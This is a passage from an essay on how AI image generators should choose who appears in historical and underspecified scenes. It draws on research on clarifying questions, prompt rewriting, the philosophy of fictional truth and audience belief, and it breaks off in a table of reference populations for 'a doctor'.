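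Other critics also wanted diversity but disliked Google's method. Popular Science quotes an X user who thought it was important for AI companies to portray diversity but found that Google's version felt "bolted on". An article for the Australian Academy of the Humanities rejects the claim that Gemini was part of a "woke" plot, and describes hidden additions to prompts as a brittle fix for models that companies find impractical to retrain. The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* opens by asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to make fake pictures of Nazis.

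### Showing the people who were there

Proponents of this view suggest looking for people who were present but are usually left out of pictures. A model would leave Jefferson white and add Hemings, or include Cato when drawing Mulligan's shop.

A cattle drive from Texas to Kansas in the 1870s shows how this could work. Most viewers expect a white crew because of Western films. In the 1960s the historian Kenneth Porter used surviving lists of trail crews to estimate that about 63% of the men were white, 25% Black and 12% Mexican. On average, a crew of 12 would have had seven or eight white men, three Black men and one or two Mexicans. If crews had formed at random from that pool, about 0.4% of them (0.63¹²) would have been all white.

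Hiring wasn't random, so all-white crews were certainly more common than that. Porter's shares are also disputed, and historians who work from census returns get a much lower figure for Black cowboys. But even if only 5% of the men were Black, random hiring would have put at least one Black man in nearly half of all crews of 12.

A rule that assigned race and sex by the world's population would produce a crew that was mostly Asian and half female. A rule that assigned race at random in Porter's percentages would come closer but still get the jobs wrong. Porter found that Black hands often worked as cooks or horse wranglers and very rarely became trail boss, whereas random assignment would put a Black man in charge of a quarter of the drives. To show the crew accurately, a model needs information about who did which job. It could also draw on real people such as Bose Ikard, who was born into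 slavery and became one of the cattleman Charles Goodnight's most trusted riders.

Developers would need better sources for this than they usually have. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures of everyday activities in ten periods with three open models, and found that the people in them often didn't match plausible demographics for the time. They judged plausibility by a language model's estimates rather than historians', which suggests that little ready-made reference data exists. They also found that each model produced 86% to 93% of its seventeenth-century pictures in a single style, either painting or engraving. European art of that period gives far more space to people who could pay for a portrait than to their servants, so a model trained on it will probably do the same.

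Facts in the prompt can help, but the image model also has to be capable of drawing what they describe, as DALL·E's failures with Ezekiel Gillespie showed. Collecting more pictures also creates problems. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities article, Google once tried to improve its facial recognition data by offering gift cards to homeless people with dark skin in exchange for their biometric data. Using digitised archives would avoid that abuse, but someone would still have to identify the people in old photographs whom the captions don't name.

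The proposal also has a drawback for representation. In many Western settings before the twentieth century, the people of colour historians can document were enslaved or poor, so accurate pictures would often show them serving someone else. Okieriete Onaodowan, who played Madison in *Hamilton*, was glad to have a part that wasn't in yet another show about "a messed-up black kid". Cato and Ikard show that the record includes other kinds of lives, but a developer can't accurately present those lives as typical.

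The proposal has little to offer where a group really was uniform. A wide view of the US Senate in 1850 could include the women who watched debates from the gallery, but a portrait of one senator could not. The prompt "a German soldier in 1943" presents a similar problem. The army did include Indian and Central Asian recruits, who are overlooked, but they were so few that a model that drew them often would mislead. A user who wants to see a wider range of people in that war would have to ask for a different scene, such as a German factory with Polish and Soviet forced labourers.

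## The view that the user's request should decide

Suppose three people type "a Viking crew at sea" into an image generator. A teacher preparing a worksheet on the ninth century needs people who could plausibly have been aboard. A designer making a board game in which Viking ships reach India and Peru may want sailors from four continents. The editor of a rowing club's newsletter needs something cheerful for the front page and probably hasn't thought about who should be in the crew.

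No fixed rule about Vikings would suit all of them. People who hold the fourth view would leave the decision to the user, whom they see as the picture's author or director. The system is then more like a commissioned illustrator, who finds out what a drawing is for before starting it. Treating the user as the director answers one complaint about casting for representation, which is that no director makes the choice when a model applies a general rule.

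Supporters of this view agree with the historical-record camp that the crew in the teacher's picture should look Norse, but their reason is that the teacher needs accuracy, which another user may not.

### Mitchell's argument from foreseeable uses

Margaret Mitchell founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her. In February 2024 she argued in Time that Gemini's pictures showed Google had failed to apply the lessons of AI ethics. Before releasing a system, she wrote, developers should work out how people will use and misuse it, and design for each use. Historical pictures were an obvious use, but Google seemed to have taken a "one size fits all" approach.

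Mitchell thought Gemini needed some way to determine whether a user was seeking historic or diverse imagery, and whether the request was ambiguous or malicious. She credited Google with foreseeing that a model left uncorrected might show too many white people in neutral or positive scenes. She guessed that the staff who were good at anticipating how people would use the model had too little influence. She had left Google by then and offered no inside evidence for this.

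Her proposal is a rough outline. "Historic or diverse" leaves out requests that are both, such as a crowd at the London docks in 1800, and she didn't explain how software would tell one kind of user from another.

### What companies have published about filling gaps

The most detailed public rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It tells them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. They may use context, background knowledge and the user's history to infer that intent. If it is still unclear, they should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. They should also presume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

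OpenAI illustrates this with examples. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York and say so. If a user asks who plays for the Giants, it should ask which team, unless it already has information that the user follows the San Francisco team. If a user asks what to say to "my nurse", the model shouldn't call the nurse "her". A text reply can simply say "your nurse", but an image model has no equivalent way to leave the nurse's gender unspecified.

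OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Context alone can shift some defaults, such as tone and style, but others, such as truthfulness, change only if someone explicitly asks. OpenAI doesn't say which kind covers the people in a historical picture. A conversation about a fantasy game is enough to change the members of the Viking crew if that choice counts as style. If it counts as truthfulness, the game designer has to ask explicitly for an unhistorical crew.

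OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The notes mention new guidance on teenagers and false premises, but nothing about when to ask a question.

OpenAI has been clearer about requests that do describe the people. In its March 2025 card for image generation in GPT-4o, it said it expects the model to follow attributes the user specifies, "even if that means being historically inaccurate". A user who types "a Black woman as a US senator in 1850" should therefore get that image. The cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't repeat or withdraw this rule. The Model Spec gives a similar example for text, in which a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics. The model should supply them because that user would not reasonably expect them to be true.

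Google's Raghavan promised accuracy for both stated attributes and historical settings, but he didn't say which should take priority when they conflict, as in the request for a Black woman senator in 1850. For open requests, he relied on a presumption about users, writing that someone who asks for football players or a dog walker "may want to receive a range of people".

A developer can also try to add as little as possible to the user's request. *Lens* (2026), a paper on an image model of that name, prints the instructions for its prompt rewriter. The rewriter must preserve everything the user described, infer only what the request clearly implies, and never ask questions. These instructions protect the game designer's stated wishes well. But a rewriter that follows them strictly adds neither race nor sex to "a firefighter", so the image model's training data supplies both.

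### Working out what a picture is for

Intent inference means estimating a user's purpose from the available evidence, including the request, the conversation, the product and any saved settings.

| Source | Example | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "historically accurate", or a named battle | Reconstruction |
| Wording | "my character", or "in a world where" | Free fiction |
| Conversation | Ten minutes of questions about ship burials | Reconstruction |
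| Product | A newsletter template | Generic illustration |
| Settings | A saved note that the user writes alternate history | Free fiction |

A user who asks for a reconstruction wants to see what was probably there, while a user writing free fiction is inventing and borrowing the look of the past. A generic illustration only has to be recognisable and suit the page. The wording of a request can suggest which of these the user wants, but it isn't conclusive. Naming a battle suggests a reconstruction, for example, but people who write alternate history also name battles.

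A system can then turn the cues into odds. Suppose it starts with even odds between reconstruction and free fiction, and the user then mentions a worksheet. If people who want a reconstruction mention worksheets four times as often as people who want fiction, the probability of reconstruction rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. A real system would probably not do this calculation explicitly, but a language model can make a similar rough judgment from the conversation.

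OpenAI already requires judgments about purpose in a related area. Its March 2025 system card allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts, so whether an image can show the swastika on a 1943 German uniform depends on the image's purpose.

### One picture, several pictures or a question

Once it has the odds, the system can draw one picture, draw several different ones, or ask. Decision theory gives a way to compare these options. The expected value of drawing a picture y is its value under each reading r, weighted by the probability of that reading:

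value of drawing y = Σ P(r) × U(y, r)

If the system asks first, and the user answers clearly, it can draw the best picture for whichever reading is correct. The question has a cost c, because it takes the user's time:

value of asking = Σ P(r) × (highest U for that reading) − c

These numbers are invented. A historically faithful picture is worth 1 to someone reconstructing the past and 0.3 to someone inventing a scene. A demographically varied picture is worth 0.2 to the first person and 0.9 to the second. Asking the user a question subtracts 0.15 from the picture's value.

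| Option | 80% chance of reconstruction | 50% chance of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the faithful picture | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = **0.86** | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 |
| Draw the varied picture | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 |
| Ask, then draw | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.83 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.15 = **0.80** |

At 80%, the system should draw the faithful picture without asking, but at 50% it should ask. An answer helps only if it changes what the system draws. If the system would otherwise draw the faithful picture, asking gains 0.6 when the user is inventing and nothing when the user is reconstructing. The expected gain is therefore 0.12 at 80%, which is less than the value lost by asking, and 0.30 at 50%, which is more. With these values, asking is the best of the three options whenever the probability of reconstruction is between about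 19% and 75%.

Drawing several pictures can work better than both. If the system shows one faithful and one varied picture, and having to look through them reduces their value to the user by 0.10, the pair is worth 0.88 at 80% and 0.85 at 50%. ChatGPT Images 2.0 can already make several images from one prompt in its thinking mode.

The user must be able to tell which picture is which. A teacher who knows little about Vikings might pick the wrong crew. If half the people who wanted a reconstruction chose wrongly, the value of the pair at 80% would fall from 0.88 to 0.56, well below the value of drawing only the faithful picture. Labels would help, but the system would then have to know which picture is accurate.

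Wrong guesses also become easier to fix as products improve. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT Images 2.5 works faster and keeps more of a picture's details when a user edits it. This favours drawing first and correcting later, though only for users who notice the mistake.

### Research on clarifying questions

Researchers were testing such questions before ChatGPT existed. Mehrabi and colleagues' *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) used prompts with six main types of ambiguity. The researchers gave language models, including GPT-2, one example of each type and had them write either a clarifying question or several possible readings of the scene. They scored the results by how closely the wording matched reference answers. They also found that pictures came closer to what a person intended when that person had clarified the prompt than when the original prompt was used.

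"A Viking crew at sea" lacks detail but isn't ambiguous, since it has only one meaning. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind address this lack of detail in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024). Their system builds a "belief graph", which lists the things that might appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, and gives each entry a probability and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast, the graph might give American food a 9% probability and treat the cuisine as more important than the wood of the table.

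Hahn and colleagues built three versions. The first multiplied each entry's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and asked about the entry with the highest score. The second gave the graph to a language model, which chose the question. The third chose questions without the graph, using only the conversation and some principles, such as not asking for information the user had already given.

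The third version did best on most measures. In tests where another AI system played the user and answered up to 15 questions, it scored 0.775 for matching the target description on one set of everyday scenes, compared with 0.298 for a model that asked nothing. On another set, the scores were 0.662 and 0.371, less than the doubling the researchers report in their summary. Human raters found problems in at most 14% of any version's questions. For example, the first version asked whether there should be a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one.

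The team also surveyed 143 people who used image generators at least monthly. Wrong assumptions frustrated 60% of them at least occasionally, and 91% thought clarifying questions could help, though about a third of all respondents chose only the mildest favourable answer. The survey measured what people expected from a feature, not how they felt after answering 15 questions.

Later work has tried to get more from fewer questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question much as in the worked example:

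V(a | h) = E[max E[U(y) | h, a, o]] − max E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a possible question, o is the user's answer and y is the result. In both terms, the system picks the y with the highest expected value. The formula gives the difference between the value the system can expect after hearing the answer and the value it can expect now. At even odds in the Viking example, that is 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30, before subtracting a penalty for asking.

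Researchers trained an assistant to recover details missing from image requests. They took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as short requests. A language model with access to the full description played the user, answering only what the assistant asked and sometimes simulating a user running out of patience. The assistant was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the training helped people match reference pictures more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

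A system can ask its question with pictures instead of words. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes one that shows sample pictures and lets the user pick. Someone who wants an app icon for hiking might see mountains, backpacks, boots and trails, with an "Other" option if none is right.

None of these projects was designed to decide who should appear in a scene from the past, and their methods would need adapting. A system that asks about whatever is most uncertain would ask about a firefighter's sex but not that of a German soldier in 1943, which is hardly in doubt. For the soldier, the user's purpose is uncertain. "Is this for a history lesson or a story?" is easier to answer than "What race should he be?" and less likely to offend, and the answer would also settle the uniform and the background. Pranav M R and colleagues make a similar point with a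 picture of a family at breakfast, where the table matters more than the food if the user is advertising furniture.

### What hidden rewriting cost people who knew what they wanted

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence that a system can hinder its user. In December 2023, the researchers asked 1,893 online participants to reproduce a target picture with an image generator. Each participant was given one of 15 pictures, drawn from marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best picture was among the top 20%.

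The researchers randomly assigned people to DALL·E 2, to DALL·E 3 with its usual GPT-4 rewriting, or to DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 not to change their prompts. None of the participants knew that their prompts might be rewritten. Software scored how similar each prompt's pictures were to the target.

When GPT-4 was mostly prevented from rewriting prompts, DALL·E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 users on the similarity scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation. With rewriting on, their lead was only 0.0069. Rewriting had removed 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%). The researchers found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning of prompts. Some prompts in the comparison group were still rewritten, so the full reduction may have been larger.

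When the team ran prompts written for DALL·E 2 on DALL·E 3, they got only about half of the improvement. The other half came from participants adapting their prompts, and DALL·E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average. This supports the idea of the user as director, since ordinary people got closer to what they wanted when the system responded to their own words.

But copying a picture is an unusual task. Every participant had a complete image to aim for, and Jahani and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter's goal of making pictures more attractive and detailed didn't fit that task. The newsletter editor might prefer the rewritten version. The experiment is good evidence against overriding what users ask for, but it provides little evidence about how to fill in details they leave out.

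### When the user has no preference

Many users have no view on who should be in the picture. Most of the research on clarifying questions can't address this, because the user in those studies, real or simulated, has a target picture or a full description to work towards. In practice, a user asked about the crew may answer "I don't mind", and the question will have taken up their time and given the system almost no information.

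A supporter of this view can reply that users more often have a purpose than a preference about demographics. A teacher who asks for a picture of Vikings may never have thought about what they looked like, but anyone making a history worksheet would want to avoid misleading the class. The system can infer the demographic choice from that purpose without needing an opinion about race.

That works for the teacher but not for the newsletter editor, because almost any cheerful crew would suit the editor's purpose. In such cases the system needs a default from somewhere else, such as the historical record or a casting policy. OpenAI and Raghavan both choose such a default but attribute it to the user, OpenAI to an "average, reasonable" user and Raghavan to one who "may want" a range.

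### People who see the picture later

People other than the user often see the result. The teacher's pupils will see the Viking crew, and anyone who finds the game designer's picture online may take it for a reconstruction. OpenAI says a model should also consider the likely preferences of third parties, but concedes that a model rarely knows how people will use its output.

Counting the people whom the picture might mislead can reverse the choice. Suppose the system knows that the user is inventing the scene, so the varied picture is worth 0.9 and the faithful one 0.3. If the varied picture would do 0.7 of harm by misleading others, its net value is 0.2, and the system should draw the faithful one against the user's wishes. Under OpenAI's rule on stated attributes, the system would instead follow the user's description of the people if the user has given one. The argument for the rule is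 that the user can add a caption and is responsible for how the picture circulates, and that a system that overruled users based on guesses about future viewers would often be wrong.

Mitchell's worry about too many white faces is harder to address by following each user's request, because the harm comes from the total. Each person who asks for a doctor may be happy with a picture of a white man, and no individual user has made a bad choice, but a million such pictures could still shift what people expect doctors to look like. A developer who cares about that effect needs a policy for the whole set of pictures, which can't be worked out from individual requests.

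### Defaults based on who the user is

Systems can also use information about the user to guess what they want. In the March 2025 card, OpenAI named personalisation settings as one way to control defaults, and said it eventually wanted pictures from underspecified prompts to be "more localized to any one user's particular location". Someone in Lagos who asks for "a wedding" would then be more likely to see a Nigerian one.

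The user's location is usually the wrong evidence for how a scene from the past should look. A German soldier of 1943 looked the same whether the person asking lives in Lagos or Oslo. OpenAI's rules may already limit the use of location, because localisation can override principles ranked above a guideline only to comply with the law, and truthfulness is one of those principles. But this limit applies to a picture of the soldier only if OpenAI treats the picture as a matter of truthfulness.

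Guessing what a user wants from their identity is riskier still. A system that infers from a user's name that she wants Black characters in her stories has stereotyped her, even if the aim was to serve her better. It could also show users different versions of the same event, each made to resemble the viewer. A setting that the user has chosen doesn't raise the same problem, since someone who writes "my stories are set in an alternate Norway" is describing her work, not her race.

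Hahn and colleagues face a milder version of this problem with the prompt "a breakfast plate", which people from different cultures picture differently. Their system lets the user choose a cuisine, such as American, Indian, European or Chinese, or type another, so an Indian user who wants bacon and eggs can ask for them.

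## Whether a generated picture makes a claim about the past

If a picture of a Tudor queen gets her face wrong, most people would call that an error in a school textbook but not in a theatre lobby. Supporters of freer casting argue that, as in the theatre, a varied cast misleads nobody because nobody is claiming that the past looked that way. People who think the historical record should decide doubt this, because they expect viewers to believe what they see, whatever anyone meant by it.

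The art historian Ernst Gombrich argued in *Art and Illusion* (1960) that calling an uncaptioned picture true or false makes as little sense as calling a statement blue or green. A picture captioned "Anne Boleyn, 1533" can be wrong about her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains that the philosopher Kendall Walton treated novels, paintings and films as props in games of make-believe, which direct people to imagine things. He contrasted these with textbooks and newspaper articles, which people use to claim that things are true.

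On both accounts, whether a picture makes a claim depends on how someone uses it. Generating a picture of a queen makes no claim about the past, but a publisher makes one by printing it in a chapter on the Tudors. This doesn't settle the dispute, because people also pick up beliefs from works that make no claims.

### How audiences fill the gaps in a story

In 2021 Jodie Turner-Smith, a Black actress, played Anne Boleyn in a British television drama. If no character in such a drama mentions the queen's skin colour, is the queen in the story Black, or is she a white woman played by a Black actress?

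The best-known theory of what is true in a story comes from Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*. He considers possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been, in which someone tells the story as known fact. He offers two analyses:

- **Analysis 1.** A claim is true in the story if some world where the story is told as fact and the claim holds is more like our world than any where the story is told as fact and the claim fails. Sherlock Holmes therefore has a liver, although Conan Doyle never mentions it.
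- **Analysis 2.** The comparison is with the world as the author's community openly believed it to be.

The two analyses can give different results. In one story, Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed its victim. If the snake was a Russell's viper, as many readers think, it couldn't have climbed the rope, and under Analysis 1 Holmes got the case wrong. Conan Doyle's readers saw no problem with the snake, so under Analysis 2 Holmes was right.

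Both of Lewis's analyses initially imply that Anne Boleyn is white in the story, because she was white and viewers believe she was, unless something in the drama contradicts this. But viewers see a Black woman in every scene. If the actress's skin colour is part of the story's explicit content, both analyses imply that Anne is Black. They also imply that Elizabeth I is a Black woman's daughter and, presumably, that at least one of Anne's parents was Black. Lewis's analyses can't settle whether the actress's skin colour is part of the explicit content, because they take that content as their starting point.

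Analysis 1 and Analysis 2 give different answers where popular belief is wrong. If a novel set in a Roman fort describes nobody's face, the garrison has whatever mix of people really served there under Analysis 1, but the mix that the author's community assumed under Analysis 2, which may be entirely white.

Walton described two similar rules. Under his reality principle, we ask what else would really have been true if the story's basic facts were true, and under his mutual-belief principle, we ask what the author's society believed would have been true. He considered both to be rules of thumb, and the second has ugly results. In *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, Badura and Berto make this objection to Lewis's Analysis 2 with the example of an anti-Nazi novelist in Nazi Germany who writes about a Jewish hero. If the society's shared beliefs fill the gaps, it is true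 in the story that the hero is a lesser human being than his Nazi enemy, which the novelist would have rejected.

Walton also thought that audiences should leave some questions alone, which he called "silly questions". Examples are how Othello, a soldier, composes such superb verse on the spot, and why all the diners in Leonardo's *Last Supper* sit on the same side of the table. The verse and the seating are there for the audience's benefit, so looking for reasons inside the story misses the point. "Why has nobody at court noticed that the queen is Black?" may be another silly question, because the explanation is how the producers cast the drama.

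However, a question about a story can stop being silly. *Elusive Fictional Truth* argues that something true in a story by default can stop being true once someone draws attention to a possibility the audience had been ignoring. For example, if a courtier insulted the queen's complexion, viewers could no longer ignore it.

Friend (2017), in *The real foundation of fictional worlds*, gives reality a larger role. Under her "reality assumption", everything true in the real world is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. A reader of Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall* who doesn't understand a reference to some Tudor event should find out what happened, not what other readers believe. The assumption makes Anne in the television drama white by default. If the drama does make her Black, the assumption still keeps the rest of Tudor England as it was.

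Friend supports this with an experiment by Weisberg and Goodstein (2009). Participants read three stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic, then judged whether true facts that the stories never mentioned also held in them. For the realistic story, they accepted about three-quarters of the facts from mathematics and science. For the other two, they accepted only about half of the scientific facts. They were also less willing to accept facts that could easily have been different, such as which city is the US capital. Who lived at the Tudor court is a fact of that kind, so the experiment is only weak evidence that audiences correctly fill in what people there looked like.

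### The argument for matching actor and character

In *The Aesthetics of Actor-Character Race Matching in Film Fictions*, Mag Uidhir (2012) asked whether a mismatch between an actor's race and a character's can be an artistic flaw, leaving morality aside. He extended the argument to knowledge and morals in *What's So Bad about Blackface?*.

The later version depends on viewers carrying beliefs both into and out of a film. They import facts about the real world, including facts about race. They also export beliefs from the film to the real world, because a film that resembles reality in some respect encourages them to believe what it shows in that respect. A visible mismatch makes what viewers import and what they export conflict. *Memoirs of a Geisha* (2005) encourages viewers to assume that Japanese people look Japanese, but casts Gong Li, a Chinese actress, as a Japanese geisha. Informed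 viewers get conflicting instructions, while uninformed viewers may export a false belief.

Mag Uidhir gives two examples of false export. White actors playing Native Americans in Westerns often wore headbands to keep their wigs on during stunts, and many people now think that most Native Americans wore headbands or headdresses. Viewers of hospital dramas such as *ER* know that the shows are fiction, but they tend to put the survival rate after CPR at 50% to 75%. Mag Uidhir puts the real rate at under 5%, and other estimates are higher but still well below what those viewers believe.

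Mag Uidhir makes an exception for what he calls an ersatz match, in which the actor is of a different race from the character but the audience can't tell. He objects to what viewers can see, not to the actor's ancestry. Linda Hunt, a white American woman, won an Oscar for playing a Chinese-Australian man in *The Year of Living Dangerously*.

Turner-Smith's casting as Anne is an obvious mismatch. On this argument, informed viewers have to imagine a white noblewoman while seeing a Black one, and uninformed viewers could come to believe that England had a Black queen. But the argument applies only to characters whose race is essential to who they are. Muller finds it convincing for *Running Brave*, a film about discrimination against a Native American runner, but argues in *In Defense of Racebending* that race is often not central to what the audience should imagine. By that reasoning, the casting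 could plausibly be acceptable in a drama about Anne's marriage and execution.

Abell (2023), in *The Norms of Realism and the Case of Non-Traditional Casting*, gives a more general reply that answers the question Lewis's analyses leave open. Audiences work out which features of a performance belong to the character by considering the limits under which the makers worked. In *Jezebel* (1938), Bette Davis's character scandalises a ball by wearing a red dress. The film is in black and white, and the real dress was reportedly bronze. Viewers don't conclude that the dress in the story is grey, because they know the film stock couldn't show red.

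The supply of actors is another limit. Lucian Msamati, who is Black, played the composer Salieri in a 2016 production of *Amadeus*. Abell argues that if no other available actor could have conveyed as much of Salieri's jealousy and anguish, realism favoured casting him, and audiences should disregard his colour. Turner-Smith's Anne can be white in the story for the same reason. The argument doesn't extend to a film about the Chicago race riot of 1919, where the police officers should look white because viewers need to see race to follow who is on whose side.

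### A queen without an actress

Suppose a user types "a Tudor queen" and gets a photorealistic picture of a Black woman in a jewelled gown. The picture has no performer separate from the character. If viewers follow Abell's method and ask what limited the maker, they won't find a constraint such as a shortage of actors, because the model could have drawn a white woman just as easily. They therefore have no reason to disregard the woman's colour, and the picture represents the queen as Black.

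Whether a historical inaccuracy is a fault depends on genre. Mark Gatiss, who wrote a 2017 episode of *Doctor Who*, objected to casting a Black actor as a Victorian soldier, arguing that Victoria's army had no Black soldiers. Abell replies that science fiction doesn't have to get this right, especially in an episode where the soldiers try to repair a space rocket. A historical drama does have to show how people looked. Generated pictures usually come without the cues, such as a title sequence or a place on a bookshop shelf, that let viewers know which standard applies. A photographic look adds to the problem because people are used to treating photographs as records. Anyone who knows when photography was invented would recognise a colour photograph of a Tudor queen as fake, but a convincing picture of a soldier in 1943 could pass as genuine.

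Mag Uidhir's argument also changes for generated pictures. Without an actor, there is no mismatch to give informed viewers conflicting instructions, so the complaint about inconsistency no longer applies. But the complaint about false export gets stronger, because uninformed viewers lose the clue that a visible mismatch would have given them.

A defender of the casting analogy can point to painting. Renaissance artists gave the Virgin Mary Italian features and Flemish furniture even though they didn't have to cast an actress, and modern gallery visitors don't take these details as evidence about Roman Judaea. Convention lets viewers disregard the details, as the use of an actor does in film. Abell's list of limits includes social norms and conventions of format as well as the supply of actors, and she points out that audiences learn to read unfamiliar devices. A person who had seen only live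 security footage would struggle with a film that skipped from one day to the next. Viewers who knew that image generators vary faces by policy could likewise learn to disregard the faces.

That shows such a convention is possible, but viewers would need to know more than they do now. Film audiences know that casting and costume follow different aims, so they can disregard the queen's face and still take her ruff as accurate. In a generated picture, one process produces both the face and the ruff, and the ruff may be wrong too. Policies also differ between systems and over time. Google's image models drew a wide racial range of people in early 2024 and, apparently, a very narrow one two years later. Someone who comes across a picture cannot tell which policy produced it.

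The casting analogy therefore works for the person who knowingly asked for fiction, but it mostly fails for anyone who finds the picture later.

### What people learn from films and altered pictures

Viewers can learn something false even from a film with a cast list, where nobody has made a claim about the past. Andrew Butler and colleagues tested this in *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009). Students read accurate texts on historical subjects and watched clips from popular films about them. Each clip agreed with the text on some points and contradicted it on others. In *The Last Samurai*, for example, an American trains the Japanese army, but Japan had brought in French advisers.

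A week later, the students took a test on the texts. Watching the clip raised correct recall by about half when the film agreed with the text. When the two disagreed, students gave the film's version up to half the time, even though they had read the correct one.

Some students had received a warning before each clip. A general warning that films can contain errors didn't help, but a specific warning about what the film had got wrong greatly reduced the false answers. A general warning leaves viewers to work out which details to doubt, and they would have the same difficulty with the face and ruff in a generated picture. The experiment shows that people learn errors from historical films, but it didn't test whether they draw conclusions from the race of the actors.

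Altered pictures can also change how people remember real events. Dario Sacchi, Franca Agnoli and Elizabeth Loftus (2007) showed 299 people in Italy original or doctored photographs of two protests. The researchers added crowds to the famous picture of a man facing a line of tanks in Beijing in 1989, and people who saw the doctored version remembered more people being there. They also added riot police and a masked protester to a picture of a peaceful march in Rome in 2003, and people who saw that version remembered the march as more violent.

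A newer experiment, reported in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), used AI to alter the pictures. All 200 participants saw a set of original images and did an unrelated task. Each of four groups of 50 then saw either the same images again, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. The group that saw videos made from edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the original images again, and their confidence in those memories was 1.19 times as high. Edited still images also increased false memories.

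That experiment tested memory for pictures people had seen shortly before, not beliefs about history. The closest evidence on beliefs is still AlDahoul and colleagues' finding that AI-generated pictures can shift people's estimates of who works in a profession. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) describes mental processes that mostly keep fact and fiction apart but still let fiction influence beliefs about the world. The most direct test would be to show people a generated historical scene and later ask them who was there, but nobody seems to have run it.

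### From fan art to search results

The case for accuracy is strongest where viewers have good reason to rely on what they see. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, describes an understanding that can exist between an author and readers, in which the author may invent particular people and events but will keep the general facts true. Readers who trust the author can then learn from the story, but they will come to believe something false if the author is mistaken or dishonest.

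A pupil who sees a textbook illustration captioned "a Tudor merchant's household" won't think that the family really existed, but can reasonably assume that such households looked like that. An invented face can therefore mislead people about the group it represents.

| Use | What viewers can reasonably conclude from the faces |
|---|---|
| Textbook or museum panel | People in this group looked like this |
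| News report | These people, or people like them, were there |
| Answer to a factual question in a search engine or chatbot | The same as for a textbook |
| Game advertised as historically accurate | Probably the same, unless the makers say otherwise |
| Theatre poster | Who is in the cast |
| Fan art | How the artist imagines the character |

Chatbots are hard to classify because the same product serves all these uses. If someone asks what a Tudor court looked like and gets a picture, the picture is the answer to a factual question. In 2024, Google strengthened the impression that such pictures are factual by promising accurate images of historical settings. If the same person asks for a poster for a school play, there is no such promise that the faces are accurate.

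A picture that makes no claim about the past can still draw other objections. Barnes & Noble, the US bookseller, planned a series of classic novels whose covers showed the heroes as people of colour, and used AI to find books that never state the hero's race. The Black Dorothy on the cover of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* made no claim about the history of Kansas. But critics complained, according to Muller, that the company had changed only the covers, not the stories, and it withdrew the series.

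Pictures also move from one use to another. A picture made for a poster can mislead readers if it is reused in a textbook, though a faithful textbook illustration does little harm on a poster. In September 2023 the news site 404 Media reported that Google's top image result for "tank man" was an AI-generated selfie of the Beijing protester. Someone had posted it months earlier on a Reddit forum for AI art, where readers knew it was generated. Google then showed it to people who wanted to know what had happened in 1989, so it could mislead them without anyone having lied.

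Whoever uses a picture for a new purpose is responsible for the claim it then makes. But a developer can predict which pictures will mislead most if they are shared out of context. A photorealistic image of a real group, such as German soldiers in 1943, can pass for a historical record wherever it appears, while a cartoon of the same soldiers repairing a space rocket is still recognizable as fiction.

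## Which population an open request should be measured against

Anyone who calls a model's pictures biased assumes that some other mix of people would have been right. The reference population is the one that sets this standard. Critics often don't state which population they are using, and researchers don't always defend their choice. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of bias audits, found that some audits used occupation statistics, while others declared equal shares fair without justifying that target well.

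### Standards for a doctor and for a farmer

For "a doctor", a model could show every group equally often, or it could match the world's population, the population of the user's country or that country's doctors. These are the shares each standard would require for a user in the United States:

| Standard | White | Black | Everyone else | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of four racial groups | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
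| World population | 11% | 17% | 72% | 50% |
| US population | 58% | 12% | 30% | 51% |
| US doctors | 55% | 6% | 39% | 39% |

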